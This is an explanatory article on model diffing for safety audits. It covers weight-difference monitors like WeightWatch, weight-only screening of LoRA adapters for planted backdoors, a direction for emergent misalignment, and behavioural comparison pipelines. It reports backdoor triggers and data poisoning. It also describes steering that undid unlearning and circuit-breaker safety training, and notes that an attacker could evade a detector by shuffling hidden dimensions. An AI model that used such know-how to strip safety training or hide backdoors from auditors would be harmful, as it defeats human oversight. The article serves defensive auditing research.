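# Safety value of a located model difference that lacks a mechanistic explanation

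## What it means to locate a difference without explaining it

Model diffing studies what changed between two versions of a neural network, usually from before and after a round of further training. Developers of language models constantly release updates, most of which refine an earlier release, and an update can introduce unwanted behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing the intended task) and sycophancy as examples. An auditor who has both versions has an advantage, because anything the training added came from changes to numbers that the auditor can list. But auditors can often find where two models differ long before anyone can explain how the change works, and researchers disagree about how much such a finding helps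 with safety.

Take an invented case. A company trains a chat model further for customer service. Somewhere in the training data, a contractor has planted examples that make the model recommend one particular insurer whenever a customer mentions moving house. An auditor with the before and after versions could ask five things:

1. Do the models differ? (They do, and not only in the planted behaviour. The new model is also more polite and gets the company's refund rules right.)
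2. Where do they differ? An answer names weights, layers, directions or components: layers 14 to 17, say.
3. What is the difference about? "Insurance, and this insurer in particular" would do.
4. How does it work? An answer traces how the mention of a move turns into a recommendation, in enough detail to predict what would happen if someone altered one of the parts involved.
5. Can anyone remove it and keep the refund rules?

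Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. An auditor can remove a difference without understanding it by going back to the old model, but this crude fix also discards everything useful the training taught. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) can often identify the subject of a round of training from a model's output scores alone, without locating anything inside the network. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism and checking it by experiment does not automatically give researchers reliable control over the behaviour.

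A *located difference* assigns a change in a model to particular weights, layers, directions or components. A *mechanistic explanation* describes how the changed parts compute the changed behaviour, well enough to predict the effect of interventions. Barez and colleagues describe a mechanism as a *circuit*, meaning a graph of components and the information that flows between them. They do not think localisation alone is enough to identify a circuit. A component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism, and finding it does not show how the computation works.

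### What there is to subtract

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of *layers* to produce a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

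Much of the computation in both parts consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. The matrix entries are the *weights*, or parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. The vectors are the *activations*, which vary with the input. At every token position, each layer reads from a running vector, called the *residual stream*, and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. Because it is a sum, it makes sense to ask what each part contributed.

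*Fine-tuning* is training a model further after its main training. It can be supervised, where the model learns to imitate example answers, or it can use reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own answers over others. The *reference model* is the version before fine-tuning, and the *changed model* is the version after it. There are then three natural subtractions.

The *weight difference* compares the two models matrix by matrix:

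$$\Delta W = W_{\text{changed}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

If the same activation $a$ enters both versions of the matrix, the outputs differ by exactly $\Delta W a$. The method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) is based on this identity.

The *activation difference* compares the residual streams $h$ of the two models on the same input $x$, at the same layer $\ell$ and the same token position $j$:

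$$\delta_{\ell,j}(x) = h^{\text{changed}}_{\ell,j}(x) - h^{\text{reference}}_{\ell,j}(x)$$

The *logit difference* compares the scores $s$ that the two models give to a candidate token $v$ after the text $x$:

$$\Delta^{v}(x) = s^{v}_{\text{changed}}(x) - s^{v}_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

A positive value means that fine-tuning raised the score of $v$ in that context. (Adding one constant to every logit alters no probability, so what matters is which tokens rose more than the others.)

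Only the weight difference exists without any input. To measure the other two, the auditor has to choose text to run through the models, and the result depends on that choice.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) puts methods based on all three into one framework. Each method computes a difference and turns it into ranked lists of vocabulary tokens. If someone has trained a model to mention whales on a secret cue, a good method should put "whale" near the top of a list. This shows what the difference is about, but not how the cue makes the model mention whales. It can also mislead about what the difference is about. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the secret cue, but with normal answers, a method that looks for the cue ranked it just as high in the controls. The method had found something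 that fine-tuning taught the model to read, whether or not it triggered a hidden behaviour.

### Place in the weights and place in the function

Subtracting one model's weights from another's takes almost no compute and identifies every weight that changed. For many models, though, that is nearly the whole network. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured the share of stored weights that fine-tuning left unchanged in a range of published models. The share was between 0.6% and 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning, and between 36% and 92% after reinforcement learning. For example, supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model left 0.6% of its weights unchanged, and a later round of reinforcement learning on the resulting model left 69.5% unchanged.

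Even the second figure doesn't reliably show how narrowly the training acted. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight just above 1 can change only in steps of about 0.008 (smaller weights have finer steps). A change smaller than the step size leaves the stored number unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that the formerly tiny updates cleared this threshold, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The stored numbers are still the right ones for an auditor to compare if the deployed model runs on them, but a short list of changed weights doesn't show that training acted narrowly.

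What an auditor actually wants is the *functional location*: which of the changes matter for which behaviour. No subtraction gives that. A small made-up matrix shows why. Let

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The change leaves the output for an activation of $(1, 0)$ the same but shifts the output for $(0, 1)$ by $(0, 5)$, so its effect depends on the input. A hidden behaviour can work this way, with ordinary prompts producing activations that the change does not affect and a rare cue producing activations that it does. Other changes do not affect the output for any input. For example, swapping two hidden units of an MLP, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, alters thousands of stored numbers but leaves every output the same.

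The activation difference looks closer to function, since it records what the change did to a real input. But it mixes up places. By layer 20, the two models are no longer feeding the same activation into the matrix, because earlier layers have changed as well. Writing $a_c$ and $a_r$ for the activations that arrive in the changed and the reference model, the outputs of the matrix differ by

$$\Delta W a_c + W_{\text{reference}}\,(a_c - a_r)$$

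Part of an activation difference at a given layer comes from changes to that layer's weights, and the rest is inherited from earlier layers. The size of the total difference does not show how much is inherited, so a large difference at layer 20 does not establish that the responsible weights are in layer 20.

In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) worked with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original network stays frozen. They scored each adapter weight by its gradient (how strongly the training signal pushed on it) and then trained only the highest-scoring weights. Between 70% and 98% of the selected weights were in the first five layers. Yet the changed models' provisional predictions, read off at each layer, differed most from those of the reference models in the later layers.

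Finding the functional location therefore requires altering the network and observing how its behaviour changes. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) says it is still difficult to identify the weight changes behind a behaviour, and pairs two experiments for doing so. Reversion restores selected parameters to their earlier values and leaves the other updates in place. Retention keeps only the selected updates and restores everything else. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes a finer-grained method related to retention, which puts fine-tuned weights into the reference model component by component and token by token to find which ones carry newly learned facts. The results of all these experiments can be hard to interpret, because the rest of the network keeps running and may compensate, producing the effect after the part that used to produce it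 has gone.

### How spread out a change is

The insurer example put the change in layers 14 to 17, which is optimistic. A change is *diffuse* when its effect comes from many components, none of which carries it alone. A rough gauge of spread needs nothing but the weight difference. Square every weight change, add up the squares within each layer, and divide by the total for the whole network. Call layer $i$'s share $p_i$. The effective number of changed layers is then

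$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Suppose a model has 32 layers and fine-tuning changed all of them equally. Each share is 1/32, the squares add up to 32 × (1/32)² = 1/32, and $D$ is 32. Now suppose one layer accounts for 90% of the squared difference and the other 31 split the remaining 10% evenly. The large layer contributes 0.81 to the sum and the other 31 together contribute about 0.0003, so $D$ is about 1.2. All 32 layers changed in both cases, so counting changed layers would not distinguish them.

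The formula is standard. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a paper on speech language models, applies it to training gradients under the name *participation ratio* and notes that quite different distributions can give similar values. Likewise, a change shared equally among sixteen layers gives 16 whether those are the first sixteen or the last.

A more serious limitation is that $D$ measures the size of each layer's change, not what the change does. In the second case above, the layer with 90% of the change might hold the polite tone and the refund rules, while the planted recommendation is in the remaining 10%. A hidden behaviour could also depend on only one layer even when $D$ is 32. One possible fix is to replace the size of each layer's change with the effect of reverting it, but those effects need not sum to the total effect if the layers compensate for one another.

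Sehanobish and Lovering provide evidence that weight changes of similar size can have very different effects on a model's behavior. They trained weights chosen by gradient and, for comparison, equally large random selections. Under reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, the random selections changed by a similar amount overall, but the model's top-ranked tokens hardly changed. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 9.5% before training, 9.8% after training 10,000 random adapter weights, and 64.2% after training 10,000 chosen by gradient. Training the full adapter gave a slightly lower score of 62.8%.

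In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the random selections of weights did nearly as well as the chosen ones (61.6% against about 62%, averaged over seven benchmarks, for the same small model). These comparisons are between separately trained models, so they don't directly show how a behaviour is distributed inside any one of them. But if almost any selection of weights can store what a model learns in supervised training, an auditor probably shouldn't count on finding it in one particular place.

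### Audits, safety cases and three views

Researchers can check whether a diffing method works by testing it on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 of them, including models with implanted false facts about baking cakes and one that learned a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The paper warns that such narrow training leaves unusually legible traces, so a method that succeeds on these models may do worse on an ordinary update.

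An *alignment audit* is an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Researchers practise audits as games in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and others search for it. Kocher and colleagues mention a game with 52 hidden biases, in which some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. The results of a real audit may go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

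Researchers disagree about how useful an unexplained location is. One view is that it is useful as it stands. Zhong and Raghunathan act on this view when they raise an alarm because an input lines up with a direction in the weight difference, without first working out what that direction computes. Another view is that comparing behaviour works better. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, where having a language model describe behavioural differences in plain words worked about as well as a method based on internal features. A third view is that only a difference stated in interpretable features is worth much. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) pursue this approach in *Delta-Crosscoder* by learning one dictionary of features for both models and favouring the features that changed between them.

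## The view that a location is useful even without an explanation

Suppose the auditor in the insurer example has found the directions that fine-tuning changed most in layers 14 to 17, but doesn't know how they produce the recommendation. People who hold the first view would say that the auditor can use these directions before anyone traces the mechanism. The auditor could raise an alarm whenever a customer's message moves the network unusually far along one of them. The auditor could also sort a million logged conversations by how far each one went and read the top fifty, which would probably include some from people moving house. The same number could be recorded while the model is in use, or during the next round of training, and the auditor could investigate if it jumps.

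Most of the evidence concerns *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret cue, called the *trigger*. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how researchers in a US government programme on tampered models looked for backdoors in statistics of the weights, without testing what the model does. For language models, Zhong and Raghunathan provide the fullest case with their method, WeightWatch.

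### From a weight difference to an alarm

WeightWatch starts with the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream: the output matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP. For each of them, the weight difference $\Delta W$ has millions of entries. To reduce it to a few directions, Zhong and Raghunathan use *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

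$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each piece works like a rule. The vector $v_i$ is a direction in the incoming activation, $u_i$ is a direction in the output, and the number $\sigma_i$, the *singular value*, is a strength. The further the incoming activation points along $v_i$, the more the piece adds along $u_i$, multiplied by $\sigma_i$. All the $v_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, as are the $u_i$, and the pieces come in order of strength. For example:

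$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 6 \\ -0.6 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = 10 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry of the matrix on the left is nonzero, but the first piece produces nearly all of the matrix's effect, turning an activation of (0, 1) into an output of (6, 8). The second piece is a tenth as strong. If a backdoor makes a group of an MLP's hidden units push the model in some direction, Petrowitsch and colleagues expect a large $\sigma_i$ whose $v_i$ picks out those units and whose $u_i$ points in that direction.

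WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest $u_i$ from each matrix, or 40 per layer, and monitors every layer except the last three. (A backdoor too weak to reach the top 20 would escape.) While the model runs, the method takes the residual stream $a$ after each layer, at every token, and computes its cosine with each of that layer's directions:

$$\cos(a, u_i) = \frac{a \cdot u_i}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the small example, an activation of (3, 4) has a cosine of 1 with the first output direction, and (4, −3) has a cosine of 0.

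During *calibration*, the method runs on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine for each direction. Afterward, it flags any input with a token whose cosine falls outside the recorded range by more than a small tolerance. It then widens the range to include the new value, so a second use of the same trigger may not be flagged unless someone acted on the first alarm.

False alarms become rarer as inputs accumulate. If all the inputs come from the same source, the latest of $n$ inputs has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum on a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. This bound no longer holds if the traffic changes, for instance when a chatbot launches in a new country.

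### Tests on backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Other researchers had published ten of these versions, five with low-rank adapters (*LoRA*) and five poisoned during reinforcement learning. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the rest, changing all the weights, and saved 15 checkpoints for each type of trigger. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that the method flagged before the reply began and by the time it ended, and the share of ordinary chats that it flagged by mistake.

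| Training | Trigger | Flagged before reply | Flagged by end of reply | False alarms on chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| Adapter | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| Adapter | Any of three words | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Adapter | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| Adapter | "Discussing OpenAI" | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
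| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One phrase or code | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100% across nine setups, but the adapter with three alternative trigger words falls well below that range. They suspect that two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration chats and so had already widened the normal range. When they retrained the adapter with three invented words, the share flagged before the reply rose to 52.53%, but the share flagged by the end reached only 69.70%. Common words therefore don't seem to fully explain the low detection rate, although the retrained model was somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

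Older accounts of the method give lower figures. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites a detection rate of 56% to 100%. The 56% matches an earlier result for models with all weights changed and two trigger words together, for which the latest version reports 100%. Zhong and Raghunathan explain that the original training data for those models was small and uneven and made them produce incoherent text, so they generated new data and retrained the models. The higher rate comes from different test models, which suggests that detection depends quite heavily on how the backdoor was planted.

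Backdoors in the models with all weights changed began to work reliably around step 250 of training, and the researchers saved checkpoints from step 100 onwards. When the backdoor had a single trigger word, WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt even at step 100. When either of two words could trigger it, the method missed some prompts at steps 100 and 200 but none from step 300 onwards. Someone who holds the first view can call this early warning, but it also means that the method can flag a trigger before it works reliably. Petrowitsch and colleagues had the same problem with their control models.

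On the five models poisoned by reinforcement learning, using the direction caught more triggered prompts than simpler signals did. Flagging inputs by the size of the activation difference alone, with 2% false alarms, caught 96% to 97% of triggered prompts in two models but only 11.5% to 52% in the other three, while WeightWatch caught 98.7% or more in all five. BEAT, a detector that uses only a model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32%. BEAT did much better in its original evaluation, but false alarms there were measured on 100 short prompts, and the chats in this test included jailbreaks and instructions that BEAT confuses with triggers.

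In one of the five models, a single direction, the twelfth strongest in its matrix, cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, could separate the same prompts with 313 triggered examples but not with ten. Starting from the weights has an advantage here, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have no triggered examples.

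### Tests on forgotten topics

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a topic or its willingness to discuss it. Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether WeightWatch would flag questions about the removed material in three published models of this kind. By the end of the reply, it had flagged 91% of the questions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95.42% for a "circuit breaker" model, whose training disrupts its internal signals on harmful requests. For Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36.21%. False alarms on ordinary chats stayed below 2% for each model.

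The researchers also used the directions to intervene. When an input set off the alarm, they removed the part of the residual stream that lay along the flagged direction:

$$a_{\text{steered}} = a - (a \cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

With the original ranges, this method recovered about a quarter of the score that Zephyr-RMU had lost to unlearning on a test of hazardous biology. Tightening the ranges raised the recovery to 77%, but the method then also intervened on 8.54% of harmless inputs. On the circuit breaker model, harmful requests never succeeded with only a compliant opening line for the reply, but they succeeded 82% of the time when the method was added. The method worked poorly on the Harry Potter model. When asked about the spider Aragog after steering, the model named the series but credited the books to R. L. Stine and put the spider on an invented planet.

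An unexplained direction can therefore give strong control over a model's behaviour, including to someone who wants to undo safety training. The two researchers don't claim to have explained how it works. They describe their method as coarse-grained and say that it assumes singular vectors are the right units, can't handle superposition (a network packing several concepts into overlapping directions), and doesn't fully account for mechanisms. They still think it could be a useful addition to monitoring that takes few resources.

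### Sorting a million conversations

To triage directions, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through three ordinary open models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they took ten transcripts with cosine similarity near the top of the range and ten near the bottom, and had GPT-5.1 summarise each set in at most ten words. An auditor can then search the summaries for anything odd.

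Some of the findings were new. Qwen had 26 directions with "emoji" in their summaries, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and the researchers confirmed that about 0.1% of it concerned Midjourney.

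The sorting also missed political content. Such content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples the researchers sampled, but no OLMo summary mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour. In Llama, two of the ten transcripts for one direction were about Chinese political doctrine. The others were about programming, Japanese and other topics, and the ten-word summary left politics out, so an auditor who read only that summary would have missed the political transcripts.

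Sorting logged transcripts can reveal a behaviour only if at least one transcript shows it, so it finds nothing if the trigger never appears in the logs. The alarm has the opposite problem, because triggers in the calibration chats widen the range treated as normal and hide later uses. An auditor who uses the same logs for both has to read the extreme transcripts before treating them as normal.

### Screening adapters without running them

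Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and few users check one before installing it. An adapter is a weight difference, so someone screening it can examine it without the original model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tried to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones without running any model.

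They reduced each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices. The first two, the largest singular value and the overall magnitude of the change, measure size. The next two measure concentration. One is the largest singular value's share of the total, which is 0.8 for singular values of 8, 1 and 1, but 0.4 for 4, 3 and 3. The other is the entropy of the shares, which is low when a few singular values dominate. The fifth number, kurtosis, is high when a few matrix entries are far larger than the rest.

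For each of three small model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), the study fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters. An earlier version of the study, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97% accuracy and under 2% false positives with 500 adapters for a single model.

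This is a good example for the first view because the flag worked even when the change was unreadable. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest output direction of one Llama matrix into vocabulary tokens to check whether the planted output, a word like "HACKED", ranked near the top. When 5% of the training examples carried the backdoor, the word ranked about fifth on average. At 1% it was usually missing from the top 20, but the classifier made no mistakes on a test set that included adapters poisoned at that rate.

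However, the adapters in the main test were similar. All of them had rank 16 (at most 16 nonzero singular values per matrix) and changed only layer 21. Each poisoned adapter used one of two triggers, "cf" or "Important update:", and the test set used the same triggers with new random seeds, so the classifier was tested on attacks it had been trained to detect. When the researchers moved the adapters to other layers, a combined score for how well clean and poisoned adapters separated fell from 0.79 at layer 21 to 0.07 at layer 9. The researchers also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector.

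*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a reason to doubt that such results carry over to other models. Lelle's statistic measures how unevenly the change is spread over an adapter's 196 matrices. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, every poisoned adapter scored above every clean one. In the 7-billion-parameter version, a randomly chosen poisoned adapter outscored a randomly chosen clean one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. None of the other weight statistics he tried did better than 70%. The random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. The exact figures are rough because Lelle had only four clean adapters at each size, but the overlap is clear. Anyone using such a statistic probably has to recalibrate it for each model.

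### Watching for a trait during training

An auditor can also use weight differences to check for a trait they already have in mind. Researchers train one copy of a model on answers that show the trait, such as "evil" replies to simple questions, and another copy on answers that show its opposite. Subtracting the second set of weights from the first gives a direction $w$ for the trait. They then compute the cosine between $w$ and the weight difference $\tau$ from a new round of fine-tuning. A high value means the new training moved the weights in a similar way to training for the trait.

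They tried this on *emergent misalignment*, where training on narrow bad data, such as harmful advice in one field, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. With a few odd exceptions, a weight difference's cosine similarity with the "evil" direction predicted whether it came from a harmful dataset or from control data, and the researchers didn't need any prompts on which the model misbehaved.

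This evidence is preliminary. The people who produced it doubt that a developer could do much with a single, possibly unreliable number for evilness, and they worry that the direction may capture only misalignment humans can already recognise. The direction would also fail if a model reasoned its way to bad behaviour while running, when training had not pushed its weights towards a bad persona. Still, a high reading has a label, evilness, which a WeightWatch flag lacks.

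### Planted changes and harmless alarms

The main objection to all this is that the tests used changes that researchers had planted, most of them concentrated. There is a mathematical reason to expect planted triggers to be easy to find. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that if training fits a matrix to a single input $a$, each step of gradient descent changes the matrix by some vector $g$ times $a^T$. Adding up the steps gives

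$$\Delta W = \left(\sum_s g_s\right) a^{T}$$

which has one singular value above zero however long the training lasts. A trigger that appears in hundreds of training examples comes close to this case. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, likewise traced planted backdoors to a few strong pieces of the weight difference. It describes two checks on this: subtracting those pieces to remove the backdoor, and adding them to a clean model to recreate it.

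Ordinary fine-tuning teaches many things at once, and the directions it produces are much harder to interpret. About half of those in OLMo and Llama, and two thirds in Qwen, got a summary containing the word "multilingual". One typical summary described multilingual chats in which the highlighted tokens were word endings or punctuation, which leaves an auditor with little to follow up. Zhong and Raghunathan also admit that an attacker could defeat their method by shuffling the changed model's hidden dimensions, although this would make the weight difference suspiciously large.

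A flag also doesn't show whether the change is harmful. In the unlearning tests, two of the three models had gone through safety training, and WeightWatch flagged harmful questions to the circuit breaker model the same way it flagged triggers in the sabotaged models. A stricter test would hold everything fixed except the harm. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) includes such a comparison, using pairs of models trained on the same prompts in the same order that differed only in whether the example answers complied or refused.

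People who hold the first view can accept most of this, since they never expected the alarm to show whether a difference is harmful. When WeightWatch flags a prompt, the auditor can read it, and if it contains a strange word, the obvious next step is to put that word into other requests and see what the model does. When a poisoned adapter is flagged by its singular values, the auditor has no such lead. Lelle therefore combines the two kinds of test, using the weights to learn that something is wrong and the model's behaviour to find out what it responds to. In his experiments the behavioural test also transferred better between models, since a threshold set on the smaller Qwen model worked unchanged on the larger one.

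## The view that comparing behaviour serves auditors better

People who think comparing behaviour serves auditors better would drop the weights from Lelle's combination and keep only the behavioural test. In the insurer example, an auditor could send the same few thousand customer messages to both versions of the model and look for patterns in the answers. If the new version keeps recommending one insurer to people who are moving house, the auditor has found the problem without examining its weights.

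The case for comparing behaviour starts from the fact that a chatbot does harm through what it writes or does. *Model diff amplification*, a research update from the interpretability company Goodfire, mentions ChatGPT encouraging self-mutilation and Gemini telling a user to die. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* uses an extremely sycophantic update that OpenAI released as its motivating example. All three problems were visible in the models' answers. A behavioural finding is also easy to check, whereas few people could check a claim about the twelfth singular vector in layer 15. If an auditor reports that a chatbot favours one insurer when users mention moving house, a journalist or regulator can mention a move and see whether it does.

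Comparing answers also takes much less access. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, say that outside auditors generally get only black-box access to models before release, so they see inputs and outputs but not internals. Kempf and colleagues add that output-only methods work for models from different companies. (Such models usually have differently shaped networks, so nobody could subtract one set of weights from the other.)

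### From paired answers to hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had both models answer each one. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then listed the differences between each pair of answers, such as "Model A is more verbose". The researchers replaced the model names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" would be grouped together, and clustered the descriptions by meaning. Gemini summarised each cluster as one hypothesis. The researchers attributed each hypothesis to the model named in most of the cluster's descriptions, and discarded the cluster if that majority was below 65%.

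They compared this pipeline with one that feeds the same answers to a separate "reader" model and looks for interpretable features that one model's answers activate more often than the other's. Both methods use only the text of the answers, not the internals of the two models being compared.

The hypotheses then face a test on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge (Gemini again) reads the hypothesis and the two answers in random order and decides which answer fits better, or that the hypothesis doesn't apply. It doesn't know which model the hypothesis names. Its verdict $J(h, t_i)$ on hypothesis $h$ and test case $t_i$ is 1 if it picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other one, and 0 if the hypothesis doesn't apply. With $n$ test cases, *frequency* measures how often the behaviour comes up, and *accuracy* measures how often it then points to the right model:

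$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}{n} \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) = 1\}|}{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}$$

Kempf and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, a known way to cause emergent misalignment. One hypothesis was that the changed model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. Its accuracy was 100% and its frequency 3.4%, which means that the judge saw such advice in 17 of the 500 cases and attributed it to the changed model every time. (Seventeen is a small number. A hypothesis with a true accuracy of 84% would get 17 out of 17 about one time in twenty.)

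Earlier work combined the two measures into a single score, roughly $f(h) \cdot (2\,\mathrm{acc}(h) - 1)$. The table applies this formula to four of the hypotheses about the changed Qwen model.

| Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
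| Makes up facts and details | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Gives potentially harmful or counter-intuitive advice, often overconfidently | Features | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |

An auditor who sorted by the single score would read about the dangerous advice last. The model's answers are indeed shorter (68 tokens on average, compared with 496 for the reference model), but that matters much less than the dangerous advice. The last row also shows that frequency depends heavily on wording, since a looser description of similar advice applied five times as often. The 3.4% frequency therefore does not estimate how often the model would do harm in use.

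The same pipeline also works on ordinary updates. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and found undocumented changes, mostly in formatting and tone. They tested the hypothesis that the newer version uses more tables by counting them, without a judge, and found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's. The hypotheses about this update were less reliable, with an average accuracy of 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the feature method, compared with over 87% on the deliberately altered model organisms.

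### Checking what an auditor reports

The ease of checking behavioural findings is an advantage only if someone checks them. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied automated auditors that look for patterns in a single model and rely on their own judgement about which ones are real. In one task, the auditor had to work out when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated the *false discovery rate*, the average share of reported patterns that are false, at between 0.4 and 1 depending on the method.

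Retesting on fresh answers fixed most of this. Madras and colleagues spent half of the queries on the search and half on testing the candidates it produced. Each candidate gets an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the pattern isn't real. The auditor sorts the candidates by e-value and keeps the top $k$, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$\frac{k \, E_k}{K} \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

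Here $E_k$ is the $k$-th largest e-value, $K$ is the maximum number of candidates, and $\alpha$ is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept. With 20 candidates and a rate of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, but ten findings need only 20 each. This rule lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target, but the auditors made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries.

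Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built similar safeguards into a comparison of two models. They group prompts by topic, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. A second language model then scores answers to new prompts by how well they fit the description of each model, without knowing which model wrote them. The proposed difference is kept only if the scores separate the two models after a correction for testing many differences at once. To test the method, the researchers gave one copy of a Gemini model a persona through its prompt. In all four runs for each of 36 personas, at least one of the descriptions kept matched the persona, even though the prompts were about other traits.

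In one of their case studies, they used ROME, a technique that writes new facts directly into a model's weights, to make ten edits to a Llama model, so the location of the change was known from the start. A standard set of yes-or-no questions about personality and values showed almost no change. But in longer answers, the edited model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the new facts had apparently affected its answers on unrelated subjects. Knowing which weights had changed would not have led anyone to expect this.

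The method's findings depend heavily on the prompts. Pope and colleagues also tested a Llama model trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 proposed differences survived on prompts about personality and values, but about ten out of 50 did on prompts that asked the model to complete text about people and other named entities. Those ten or so described vaguer and less accurate answers.

### Agents that write their own prompts

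An auditor can also change the prompts during the investigation. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes language models that do this. Each agent starts from one of 50 everyday requests, such as an email declining a job offer, then has ten turns to write prompts and read up to five answers to each prompt from both models. It is told to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to report no difference if no apparent difference holds up.

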